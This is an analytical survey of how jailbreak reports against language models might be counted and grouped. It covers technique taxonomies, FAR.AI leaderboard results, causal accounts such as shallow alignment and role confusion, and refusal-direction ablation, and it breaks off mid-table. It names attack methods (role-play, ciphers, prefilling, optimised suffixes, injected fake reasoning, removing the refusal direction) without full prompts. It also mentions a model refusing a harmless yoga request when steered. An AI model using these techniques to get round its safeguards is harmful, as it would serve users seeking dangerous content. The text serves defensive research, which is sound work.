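Researchers who had thousands of prompts to sort turned to clustering, in which a program measures how similar the texts are and groups those that are close together. Two efforts from 2024 supplied much of the data for later work. The first was "Do Anything Now", by Shen and colleagues, who analysed about 6,000 prompts in circulation, according to Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026), and identified tactics that users combined, such as deception. Piet and colleagues took their forum prompts from this collection. They started with 3,219 that Shen and colleagues had labelled as jailbreaks. Removing duplicates by source and timestamp left 2,674.

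The other was *WildTeaming*, which grouped tactics instead of whole prompts. It found about 5,700 clusters of tactics in real users' conversations with chatbots. Hossain and colleagues give that figure as the number of jailbreaks clustered, not the number of clusters. An earlier team they cite sorted 448 handwritten prompts into a handful of styles, including disguised intent, role-play and structured response.

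A developer could hardly plan repairs from either a handful of styles or 5,700 clusters. Part of the difference comes from the data, but much of it comes from how finely the researchers chose to divide the data. The more similar two texts must be before the program joins them, the more clusters it produces and the smaller they are. The prompts themselves don't determine which similarity threshold gives the correct number of flaws.

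Hossain and colleagues' own dataset has the same ambiguity. They applied each of 912 strategies from the data released with *WildTeaming* to 125 harmful requests, which gave 114,000 prompts. They also sorted the prompts into 14 types of cyberattack, such as phishing. The dataset contains 114,000 attacks if every prompt counts separately, 912 if prompts that use the same strategy count as one, and 14 if only the attacker's aim matters.

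### One place for every attack

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, replaced clusters with a fixed list of techniques. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, divide attacks that consist of a single prompt into four families:

- **Perturbation** changes the surface of a request, for example its spelling, but keeps its meaning.
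- **Encoding abuse** hides the request in a code or an unusual format.
- **Overt carriers** openly tell the model to ignore its rules or to play a role.
- **Composition and ordering** arranges harmless and harmful pieces of text so that the whole gets through.

The families split into eight categories and then into 17 techniques, and each attack has to go under exactly one technique. Maple and colleagues wanted different people to label the same prompt the same way, so that success rates could be compared between models and from year to year. They drafted the scheme from existing knowledge and tested it on attacks described between 2015 and 2025. Whenever an attack fitted two places or none, they tightened the definitions or changed the scheme, and they stopped when every attack had one place.

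Unlike clustering, sorting reports by technique requires no similarity threshold, and a new report doesn't change how old ones are grouped. "Belongs under the same technique as" is an equivalence relation. Three of the four reports are easy to place. R1 and R2 go under role-play, and R4 goes under perturbation, which includes optimised strings that attackers can attach to many requests.

R3, the role-play request in a cipher, is harder to classify. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which used the scheme to test eight models, files each attack under its dominant technique. If the judge thinks the role-play dominates, R3 counts as the same flaw as R1 and R2, and there are two flaws in all. If the judge thinks the cipher does, R3 is a separate flaw and there are three. The original proposal leaves out prompts in which no technique clearly dominates. Benchmark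 designers can do that because they choose their own attacks, but a bounty judge can't reject a report for that reason.

MLCommons calls the scheme "mechanism-first", but its rules place attacks using only observable properties of the prompt, so attacks in the same group may succeed for different reasons. Two enciphered requests would go in the same group even if one succeeded because an input classifier couldn't decode it and the other because the model's refusal training didn't cover its cipher. Sorting them by the cause of the failure would require evidence about the system they were used on.

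The benchmark results illustrate the difference. Across the eight models, 11% of plain harmful requests got unsafe answers, compared with 35.7% of requests using role-play and template attacks and 32.8% of those wrapped in a structured format. The rates for encoding attacks, direct orders to ignore the rules and both categories of perturbation were between 12.0% and 14.9%.

Maple and colleagues suggest that some models may have given a harmless answer because they couldn't decode the request, rather than because their safeguards are good at handling encoded text. A more capable model with the same gap in its safety training would understand the request and answer it. So an attack's technique doesn't show whether it failed because of a good safeguard or a weak model.

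These rates are rough because the researchers analysed only eleven attacks, with one or two in most categories. Their automated judges also marked as unsafe 37.9% of the answers that humans had labelled safe. The differences among the low-scoring categories may therefore mean nothing. The gap between those categories and role-play is much larger, although the judges' errors could also vary by type of attack.

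### New jailbreaks from old parts

A judge can list all the techniques in a jailbreak instead of assigning it to one group. R3 is then listed under both role-play and a cipher, and nobody has to decide which is dominant. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) similarly describes new attacks as recombinations of skills that attackers had already used. If that is right, new jailbreaks could keep appearing even if attackers rarely come up with new ideas.

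It would also make "novel" an awkward condition for a bounty. If a company paid only for new techniques, it would soon pay almost nobody, even though researchers kept sending it working jailbreaks. Paying for every new combination could go on indefinitely, because a few dozen techniques can be combined in more ways than anyone could test.

Some new combinations are real discoveries. Suppose an input classifier recognises role-play in plain text, and the model refuses requests that are only enciphered. Each technique fails alone, but an enciphered role-play might get past both. Other combinations are trivial, as when someone takes a working jailbreak and adds a technique that makes no difference. In both cases, the judge sees a list of familiar techniques that nobody has submitted together before, so someone has to run the prompts to find out whether the combination is a discovery.

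### Counting variants on FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's researchers have run combinations on a large scale. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, assembled 67 techniques, which they call primitives, mostly by adapting ideas from published papers, public code and online communities. There are four groups:

- 23 core strategies carry the harmful request, for example inside a fictional document.
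- 21 augmentations add something around the request, such as a persona or a false claim of authority.
- 17 transformations change its form, for example by encoding the text or turning it into an image.
- 6 follow-ups are fixed messages that the attacker sends after the model's first answer.

A variant is one complete attack, made up of one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transformation and possibly a follow-up. Most of the variety comes from the 21 augmentations. Each can be included or left out, so they alone allow 2²¹ combinations, or about two million. After excluding combinations that don't make sense, Timm and colleagues still had more than 100 million possible variants.

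The researchers tested two samples. The first contained 1,000 variants chosen at random but spread evenly over the 23 core strategies. One experienced tester put together the second, which contained 500 variants. This tester also had to cover the core strategies evenly, but could combine them with whatever had tended to work in the past.

The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. The researchers first tested each variant on eight requests per area. If it worked on at least half of the requests in an area, they tried it on 24 more from the same area. If it again worked on at least half, they ran it on the full set of 72. A variant counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in any one area. A bounty that covers several areas would set a higher bar.

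| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The share of variants that worked rose from 6.3% in the random sample to 77% in the expert one for Grok, and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini.

These numbers count successful variants, not separate flaws. If Timm and colleagues had tested 2,000 random variants instead of 1,000, they would have expected to find about 126 universal jailbreaks in Grok, even though the model would have been the same. Changing a small detail, such as the data format that holds a request, creates a new variant. The expert also reused the same proven techniques with different core strategies, so a single technique could account for hundreds of the 385 successes.

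The counts allow a fair comparison of how easily the models break, because all four faced the same variants. They don't show whether Grok has more weaknesses than Gemini. Grok might have fewer, with one so serious that a large share of the variants can exploit it.

A comparison between two versions of Grok has a similar limit. The expert's variants included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, while the numbers in the other four areas stayed about the same or rose. A single improvement is a reasonable guess for why all ten stopped working, but several changes by the developer could have produced the same counts.

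### What the rank correlation suggests

Timm and colleagues asked whether the expert had found weaknesses that random search missed. They calculated the average success rate of the random variants and of the expert ones for each of the ten combinations of the two models that broke and the five areas. The Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of rates was 0.93, where 1 means the ten combinations rank in the same order in both sets and about 0 means the orders are unrelated.

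They conclude that the expert improved attacks on the same weaknesses rather than finding different ones. This is plausible and fits the view that hundreds of successful variants exploit a much smaller number of weaknesses. But the correlation is across areas and models, so it is only indirect evidence about techniques. If a developer had put far more work into its biology safeguards than its chemistry safeguards, any two sets of attacks would do better on chemistry, and the rankings would agree even if the attacks exploited unrelated weaknesses. Something like this probably contributed to the result, since random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on either model.

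The two samples also used the same 67 techniques. The expert could combine them more skilfully but couldn't reveal a weakness that only another technique would exploit. In particular, the researchers left out attacks that a program optimises against a live model, so neither sample has a counterpart to R4.

Another of their measurements, each technique's lift, is closer to the question. Lift is the success rate of variants with the technique minus the success rate of variants without it. The researchers could calculate it from the random sample because each technique appears there in some variants and not in others, more or less independently of the rest. The five techniques that the expert favoured most, compared with random search, all had positive lift. Five that the expert left out had almost no lift or made attacks worse. Much of the expert's advantage seems to come from repeating a few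 effective techniques and avoiding useless ones.

Lift also depends on the target. Timm and colleagues found three techniques that raised success across both vulnerable models and all areas, and three whose effect varied. Because lift is an average over many variants, a technique with high lift may have no effect in a particular jailbreak.

### Discounting near-duplicates

Timm and colleagues recognise that raw jailbreak counts can mislead. They describe two imaginary models, each with ten known jailbreaks. One model's jailbreaks are all minor variations of a single technique, while the other's are ten different approaches. They consider the second model more exposed, and their estimate of what it would cost an attacker to break a model includes a correction for this difference.

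The correction doesn't affect the counts of 63, 18, 385 and 231, or the headline costs of about $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Those costs are the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found, so Grok's 63 cost around $3,650 in total. If all 63 were versions of one idea, the cost per distinct idea would be around $3,650 rather than $58.

The correction begins with the list of techniques in each variant. Any technique that every variant in the pool contains is removed, because it can't help to tell them apart. The similarity of two variants, u and v, is then the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. This is known as the Jaccard overlap:

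ρ(u,v) = |u ∩ v| / |u ∪ v|

It is 1 if the two lists are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Each variant also gets a weight, w, which is the estimated chance that it would pass both a quick trial and a longer test of reliability. Variants that hardly ever work have weights close to zero and so barely affect the result. The effective number of successes is:

N = (Σ w(v))² / Σ w(u) × w(v) × ρ(u,v)

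The sum in the denominator runs over every ordered pair of variants, including each variant paired with itself. Timm and colleagues adapted the formula from the effective sample size in survey statistics, which is the number of equally weighted, independent answers a sample is equivalent to.

Suppose three variants contain the techniques {a,b,c}, {a,b,d} and {e,f,g}, and all work equally well, so each has a weight of 1. The first two share two of the four distinct techniques they contain, so their overlap is 0.5. Neither shares anything with {e,f,g}, so the other overlaps are 0. The numerator is 3² = 9. In the denominator, the three variants paired with themselves contribute 3, and the overlapping pair contributes 0.5 twice, once in each order, for a total of 4. The three successes therefore count as 9/4 = 2.25.

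The cost estimate is multiplied by the ratio of the uncorrected number to the corrected one. Here that ratio is 3/2.25, so the estimated cost of breaking the model is a third higher than if the three variants had nothing in common.

The same method applies to the four reports if R4's optimised string counts as its own technique. R1 and R2 both use only role-play, so their overlap is 1. R3 combines role-play with a cipher, so its overlap with each of them is 0.5. R4 shares no technique with the others. With equal weights, the numerator is 16 and the denominator is 4 + 2 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 8, so the four reports count as exactly two.

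The discount can be very large when there are many successes. If every pair of k equally weighted variants overlaps by the same amount ρ, the formula reduces to k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), which can't exceed 1/ρ however large k becomes. If that overlap were 0.1 (an invented figure), Grok's 63 random successes would count as 8.75 and its 385 expert successes as 9.8, so the sixfold difference in the raw counts would almost disappear.

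The formula also avoids the problem of transitivity, because it never puts variants into groups. For example, in the series {a,b,c}, {b,c,d} and {c,d,e}, each variant has an overlap of 0.5 with the next, but the first and last overlap by only 0.2. A judge who counted any overlap of 0.5 or more as a duplicate would have to say that the middle variant duplicates both of the others, but that those two don't duplicate each other. The formula gives an effective number of about 1.67, which is usable in a cost estimate but less helpful to a bounty programme, which has to tell three researchers which of them, if any, submitted a duplicate.

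The correction is open to question even in a cost estimate. Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who tries the variants in random order until one works. Similarity among the working variants doesn't change how soon this attacker succeeds on average, because only their number matters. The correction makes more sense for attackers who have a different set of techniques. If all the working variants rely on one technique that such an attacker doesn't know, none of them will be usable.

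The researchers varied several other settings, such as the length of the quick trial and the success rate needed to count as universal, and the order of the models didn't change. They didn't vary how they measured overlap.

### When overlap gives the wrong answer

The overlap measure weights every technique equally, whether or not it helps the attack. Consider two successful variants, {a,b,c,d} and {a,e,f,g}. They share one technique out of seven, so their overlap is 1/7 and they count as 1.75 successes. But both may depend wholly on technique a. If so, defending against a would stop both, and the measure has counted one weakness as nearly two.

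The result can be even worse if every variant in the pool contains *a*. The correction then removes *a* from the lists before comparing them, the overlap falls to zero, and the two variants count as two full successes. FAR.AI's samples probably avoid this because they include so many techniques, but a small set of bounty reports might not.

Measuring overlap can also merge separate weaknesses. The variants {a,b,c} and {a,b,d} share two of their four techniques, so they count as 1.33 successes. But if a and b are padding, one variant works because of c and the other because of d, and the developer has two problems to fix.

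Padding is probably common in variants that a program assembles at random. If each of the 21 augmentations has an even chance of being included, two variants will share about five of the roughly sixteen that appear in at least one of them. With the other techniques counted as well, their overlap will be around 0.3 by chance alone. By the formula above, an overlap of 0.3 between all pairs would keep the effective number below four, no matter how many weaknesses the variants exploited.

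The result also depends on how the list divides techniques. The variants {a,b} and {a,c} have an overlap of 1/3. If a revised list splits a into two techniques that always occur together, the overlap rises to 1/2, although neither prompt has changed. Similarly, two variants that differ only in their cipher look less alike on a list that treats each cipher as a separate technique than on one with a single entry for encoding. But a classifier that never decodes text would miss both variants for the same reason.

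Tests on the model might solve this, though a longer list of techniques can't. A tester could remove one technique at a time from a successful variant and run it again. For {a,b,c,d}, four further trials would show whether a is the only technique that matters. However, if b and c can substitute for each other, removing either one makes no difference, and the tester might wrongly conclude that neither matters. The tester would have to remove both together. Models also vary in their answers, so each trial needs many requests. Timm and colleagues' reliability test, for example, assumes 103 attempts per variant.

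Tests like these remove the view's main advantage, that a judge needs only the text. They also don't settle whether two different techniques exploit the same weakness. The text can still be useful for sorting reports before anyone tests them. Someone with a thousand old reports could use shared techniques to pick out the twenty most similar to a new one, then test on the model whether they depend on the same weakness. This search would miss any old report of a jailbreak that exploited the same weakness through unrelated techniques, so finding no similar reports would be poor evidence that the new one is novel.

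## Same cause: why the safeguards failed

People who count jailbreaks by cause treat two as the same if one shortcoming of training or design explains both, however different the prompts are. For example, they would count a jailbreak in Morse code and one in a little-used language as the same if both worked because the model's refusal training consisted almost entirely of plain text in major languages.

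### Two failures of safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes of safeguard failure that researchers still use to sort attacks. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. For instance, a user can tell the model to open its answer with enthusiastic agreement. The model tends to follow this instruction because it looks harmless. It then tends to carry on and answer, because in ordinary text a refusal rarely follows such an opening.

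The second cause is mismatched generalisation. A model's initial training uses far more varied text than its safety training, so the model learns abilities that the safety training never covers, such as reading Base64, a standard code for writing data as letters and digits. It may then understand an encoded request without having learned to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on 32 harmful requests, and altered some of the methods to test their explanation. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to seven requests when told to open with enthusiasm, but to only two when told to open with a neutral greeting. Telling it to avoid common refusal phrases worked on eight requests, and reversing those instructions worked on none. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand Base64 requests, while the more capable GPT-4 gave harmful answers to eleven of them.

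These results are consistent with both causes but don't show how much each contributes. The enthusiastic opening may work because following instructions conflicts with safety. It may also work because the safety training contained no refusals after such an opening, which would be mismatched generalisation. To find out, someone would have to change the training and test the model again. Wei and colleagues couldn't do that with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and they describe their evidence as "indirect confirmation".

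By their account, the role-play reports R1 and R2 exploit competing objectives. R3 also exploits mismatched generalisation if the safety training didn't cover its cipher. R4, the string of optimised nonsense, doesn't clearly fit either category.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) adds a third cause, lack of robustness, which covers attacks like R4. The paper represents the training data as overlapping regions. The largest holds all the text from the initial training, and two smaller ones hold the helpful and the harmful answers that developers use in safety training. Competing objectives arise where the helpful and harmful regions overlap. Mismatched generalisation arises in the parts of the largest region that safety training doesn't cover. Lack of robustness arises where examples are sparse inside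 the harmful region, so a small change to a prompt can switch the model from refusing to answering.

The last two causes differ in whether the safety data had no examples or too few. This is hard to judge from outside the company because developers rarely publish that data. Peláez-González and colleagues also have a fourth class for mixed attacks. Of the ten text attacks in it, eight combine two causes and two combine all three. They assigned the labels from published descriptions of the attacks, not from experiments.

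### The first few words of an answer

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) traces several attacks to a more specific fault. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens, which is enough to start a refusal, and has much less effect on later ones. They call this shallow safety alignment.

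In one experiment, a version of Llama-2-7B with no safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When the researchers started its answers with the words "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The model could already finish a refusal, so safety training only had to teach it to begin one. This dependence on the opening words is a weakness, because when the researchers supplied the start of a harmful answer, safety-trained models continued it more than half the time.

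This fault could explain three attacks that look different. In prefilling, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. Optimised strings like R4 usually work by making an agreeable opening more likely. In the third attack, the attacker varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words, until an answer happens to start without a refusal.

Qi and colleagues tested the explanation by trying to fix the weakness. They further trained the safety-trained Llama-2-7B on 256 examples of answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal, mixed with ordinary harmless requests. They then repeated all three attacks.

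| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling with 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling with 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised string, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised string, second set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied settings, first set of requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied settings, third set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

This is good evidence of a shared cause, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and all three attacks became less successful. The repaired model did nearly as well as before on ordinary requests, where its answers beat a reference model's 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. This suggests that it didn't resist more attacks just by becoming more cautious about everything.

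However, while the repair cut the success rate of prefilling by over 90%, it cut that of optimised strings by only 50% to 71%. Either the repair was incomplete or the strings also exploit another weakness. An experiment on activations in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) supports the explanation that these strings work because the safeguards are shallow, though it doesn't exclude a second weakness.

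Among newer repairs, the staged training in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training between the 20th and 100th tokens, and made models more resistant to prefilling. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead keeps safety concentrated in an explicit decision that the model learns to write and then follow. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) still describes deep alignment as an open challenge.

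Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, look for the cause of the shallowness itself. Language models tend to continue whatever they have begun, which Lyu and colleagues call autoregressive consistency. Suppose that, once a refusal is under way, an untrained model already gives the right next token a probability above 1 − ε. Lyu and colleagues prove that the gradient of the model's predictions at that point, which governs how much it can learn there, is then smaller than

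C√(2ε)

where C is a constant. If ε is 0.02, the limit is 0.2C, so the later tokens teach the model little and most of the learning happens at the start. But in the two Llama models they measured, the probabilities were only around 0.5. The limit is then C itself, which rules out very little, so the proof applies to an idealised model and only loosely to real ones.

Lyu and colleagues also obtained harmful answers by inserting a short harmful passage well into a refusal. Whether this attack exploits the same flaw as prefilling depends on how far back the analyst traces the causes. Safety training that protects only the opening doesn't explain the attack, because the opening was a proper refusal, but the model's tendency to continue the text so far, called autoregressive consistency, explains both. A deeper cause may also be harder to remove. A model couldn't write a coherent paragraph without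 autoregressive consistency, so Lyu and colleagues propose training it to break off harmful text wherever it occurs.

### Role confusion

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, propose a cause that depends more on who seems to be speaking. A chat system tags each stretch of text with a role (unrelated to role-play), such as the user's message, a web page or the model's own reasoning. The model should give each role a different amount of authority. Ye and colleagues argue that models identify roles mainly by how the text sounds, so text that imitates a trusted role gains that role's authority.

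One test of this used an attack that adds an imitation of the model's reasoning to a user's message. Six OpenAI models had complied with at most 4% of harmful requests, whether plain or using standard jailbreaks, but the new attack succeeded about 60% of the time. It worked almost as well with absurd justifications (60%) as with plausible ones (63%), so its success probably didn't depend on how good the argument was. When another model rewrote the text to keep the argument but remove the style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

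Activations gave similar evidence. Across 626 attempts, the success rate was 9% when the model's activations were least like those from its own reasoning and 90% when the resemblance was strongest. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,000 attempts to hijack an AI agent with commands hidden in a web page. The success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the agent's activations more strongly represented the commands as the user's. Someone counting by cause could therefore treat fake reasoning and fake user commands as one flaw.

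Ye and colleagues changed the prompts in their experiments but not the models. A stronger test would repair how a model recognises roles and check whether both attacks stop working. Their paper leaves open whether other families of attack have the same cause. R1 doesn't obviously share it, because a fictional character needn't sound like any of the trusted roles.

### The Four-Checkpoint study

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, set out to find which safeguard fails. They picture four checkpoints in a row. The first two examine the wording and the intent of the request, and the last two examine the wording and the intent of the answer. They designed 13 techniques, each aimed at one checkpoint:

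- three disguise the wording of the request, for example by replacing letters with symbols;
- four give the request a respectable purpose, such as research;
- three ask for an answer in an unusual format and in milder words;
- three turn the question round, for example by asking how to detect a crime instead of how to commit it.

They applied these to 81 harmful requests, though three requests about copyright received only the first three techniques. Including the plain requests, each of three models received 1,104 test cases, for a total of 3,312. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the three, graded every answer from 0 for a full refusal to 3 for full compliance. Its grades matched human grades in 91 of 100 checks. The table gives the average grade as a percentage of the maximum.

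| Target of the technique | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 7% | 7% | 21% |
| Wording of the request | 10% | 8% | 22% |
| Intent of the request | 62% | 45% | 72% |
| Wording of the answer | 87% | 51% | 78% |
| Intent of the answer | 82% | 80% | 78% |

The results don't show that the four stages fail separately. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju acknowledge that prompts aimed at the answer also gave a respectable purpose, so those prompts' high scores partly reflect techniques aimed at the request. They could see only the models' replies, not which safeguard had let a request through. They also call the row of checkpoints an abstraction, since safety training affects how a model handles both requests and answers.

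Some results for single techniques don't fit this account well. On Claude, the three unusual formats scored 24%, 54% and 74%, so techniques aimed at the same checkpoint had very different effects. The lowest was below the scores for all four respectable purposes used without a special format (35% to 60%). If the checkpoints worked independently, a trick against a later one shouldn't make the earlier ones harder to pass. Perhaps the odd format made the whole prompt look suspicious, though differences in how the prompts stated their purpose may also have contributed. A better test would use a system whose safeguards the experimenter could switch off one at a time.

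### Too few causes, and too many at once

A bounty programme that paid once for each of Peláez-González and colleagues' three causes would pay three bounties and then close every later report as a duplicate. If it counted shallow training as the cause, it might pay only one, because "nearly all recently proposed jailbreak attacks" exploit shallow training, according to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025). Grouping jailbreaks this broadly may help guide research on training, but it doesn't help someone with a hundred reports decide which to handle first.

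Many jailbreaks also exploit several causes together. On Claude v1.3, Wei and colleagues' enthusiastic opening worked on none of the requests by itself, the ban on refusal phrases on 16%, and Base64 on 38%. A prompt combining all three worked on 66%. Even with no overlap, the three methods used separately would have worked on only 54%, so some requests succeeded only with the combination. Under the causal view, that prompt, like R3, belongs to two groups.

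Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, found a similar increase in gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. One technique alone succeeded in one of seven categories of harm, and combining it with two others succeeded in five. They blame an overload of the model's safety reasoning, which they treat as mismatched generalisation. However, they report a separate result for only one of the three techniques, so one of the other two may account for most of the increase.

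Causal labels can also conflict. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still divides all jailbreaks between Wei and colleagues' two causes, and so does *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025). But researchers who use the same labels often apply them differently:

| Type of attack | Competing objectives | Mismatched generalisation | Lack of robustness |
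|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised nonsense | *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* | | Peláez-González and colleagues |
| Synonyms for sensitive words | | Wei and colleagues | Peláez-González and colleagues |
| Educational or research purpose | Shida and colleagues | Dhahbi and Thimmaraju | |
| Answer that opens with agreement | Wei and colleagues | Peláez-González and colleagues | |

Researchers disagree on what kind of thing a cause is. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks for causes among 37 features of the prompt, such as its number of steps, rather than in the model's training.

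A stricter version of the view would call a shortcoming the cause of a jailbreak only after someone had corrected the shortcoming, changed nothing else, and found that the jailbreak failed. This is close to the one-fix rule from software security, except that blocking the jailbreak with an output classifier wouldn't count as a correction. Qi and colleagues' repair comes closest to meeting this standard.

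### Causes and lasting repairs

The main argument for counting by cause is that repairs aimed at a technique often don't last. Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role-play. Every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried on it failed, and it even refused a harmless request in the same role-play framing. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of their other methods worked. Ye and colleagues similarly argue that developers who train models to recognise known attacks will always have another one to patch.

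Qi and colleagues' repair worked better. They trained the model on 256 examples to recover from a harmful opening. None of the examples contained optimised strings, but those strings still became much less effective. A developer who sorted reports only by technique would have had no reason to expect this.

The Claude example is also evidence against grouping jailbreaks by very broad causes. Wei and colleagues attribute both role-play attacks and the ban on phrases of refusal to competing objectives. Training had stopped the role-play attacks on Claude v1.3, but the ban on phrases of refusal still worked on 16% of requests. The two could be fixed independently, so a CVE analyst would count two flaws. Wei and colleagues suggest that removing competing objectives may require building human values into a model from its initial training, which no company could do in response to a single report.

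Narrower causes are more practical. If the cause is "the safety training contained no Base64," a developer can correct it, and it covers every jailbreak that depends on that gap, whatever else is in the prompt. But a bounty judge can't confirm the cause from the report alone, because someone has to retrain the model and repeat the attacks. That may take much longer than a researcher will wait for a decision.

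## Same internal features: refusal directions and activation patterns

Anyone with access to a model's internal computations can compare two jailbreaks without retraining the model, so a developer could start on the day a report arrives. The comparison involves running both prompts, recording what the model computes at each step, and checking whether both change the same internal signals. On this view, R1 (the role-play) and R4 (the optimised nonsense) exploit the same flaw if both weaken the same signal, even though they share no technique.

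### Activations and the refusal direction

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, and each layer adds its output to these numbers before they go to the next layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. We can treat each list as a point in 4,096-dimensional space, or as an arrow (a vector) from the origin to that point.

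Some directions in this space correspond to things the model keeps track of, such as the sentiment of a text. To find a direction for refusal, researchers run many harmful requests, which the model refuses, and many harmless ones, which it answers. They record the activations at one layer and one token position, average each group, and subtract:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

Averaging cancels most of what is peculiar to a single request, such as its topic, and leaves what differs between the two groups. To remove the direction from an activation x, they shrink r to length 1, written r̂, and subtract the part of x that lies along it:

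x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The dot product r̂ · x measures how far x extends in the direction of r̂.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two harmful requests give (4, 6) and (6, 6), with an average of (5, 6). Two harmless requests give (1, 3) and (3, 1), with an average of (2, 2). The difference between the averages is r = (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). A new harmful request at (5, 5) has a dot product with r̂ of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Removing the direction gives (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with r̂ is zero. This removes the refusal signal and leaves the part of the activation at right angles to r̂ unchanged.

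Adding r has the opposite effect. The harmless request at (3, 1) moves to (6, 5), and its dot product rises from 2.6 to 7.6, close to the harmful average of 7.8. Researchers call this kind of change steering. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still uses the same formulas to find and remove the direction in Llama 3.1 8B and the newer Qwen3-8B.

### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues made the method well known in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They tested 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to calculate a candidate direction at every layer and at several token positions after the request. They then tried the candidates on 32 more requests of each kind and kept the one that controlled refusal best with the fewest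 side effects.

Removing this direction at every layer and token largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B responded to a request for three benefits of yoga with a warning that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction had little effect on most tests of general ability, but it consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

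The results on another set of 159 harmful requests were less uniform. With the direction removed, Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79.2% of them, up from 7.0%. Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% without its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but to only 22.6% with it. Something in Llama-2 7B could evidently still prevent most harmful answers without the direction.

Arditi and colleagues also examined a jailbreak of the same type as R4. They found one optimised string that worked on Qwen 1.8B and ran 128 harmful requests three ways: alone, with the string, and with a random string of the same length. The refusal direction was strong in the activations for the plain requests and those with random strings. With the optimised string it was much weaker, at about the level seen with harmless requests.

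They then looked at the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. An attention head is a component that copies information from some tokens to others. These eight normally attend to the harmful request, but the optimised string shifted their attention to itself, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply. This shows in some detail how one string worked on one small model, but not whether a role-play jailbreak would affect the same heads.

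### A vector for each type of jailbreak

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) compared 25 types of jailbreak on four open models (two versions of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B), using 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked well enough, they subtracted the model's activations for each plain request from its activations for the same request with the jailbreak, then averaged the differences. The result is a jailbreak vector, which points from the plain request towards the altered one.

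They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random vectors almost always have a cosine close to 0. Most pairs of jailbreak vectors had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6.

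A cosine of 0.5 leaves room for both a shared flaw and separate ones. Suppose every jailbreak vector consists of a common part of length c and a part of length s that is at right angles to everything in the other vectors. The cosine between any two is then

c² / (c² + s²)

which is 0.5 when the common and individual parts are equally long.

Ball and colleagues therefore tested what the vectors do. They reran 20 successful jailbreaks of each type while subtracting one type's vector from the model's activations. If this also stopped jailbreaks of other types, the types might work in a similar way. The table gives the share of jailbreaks that still succeeded, averaged over all types.

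| Vector subtracted | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about writing style | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
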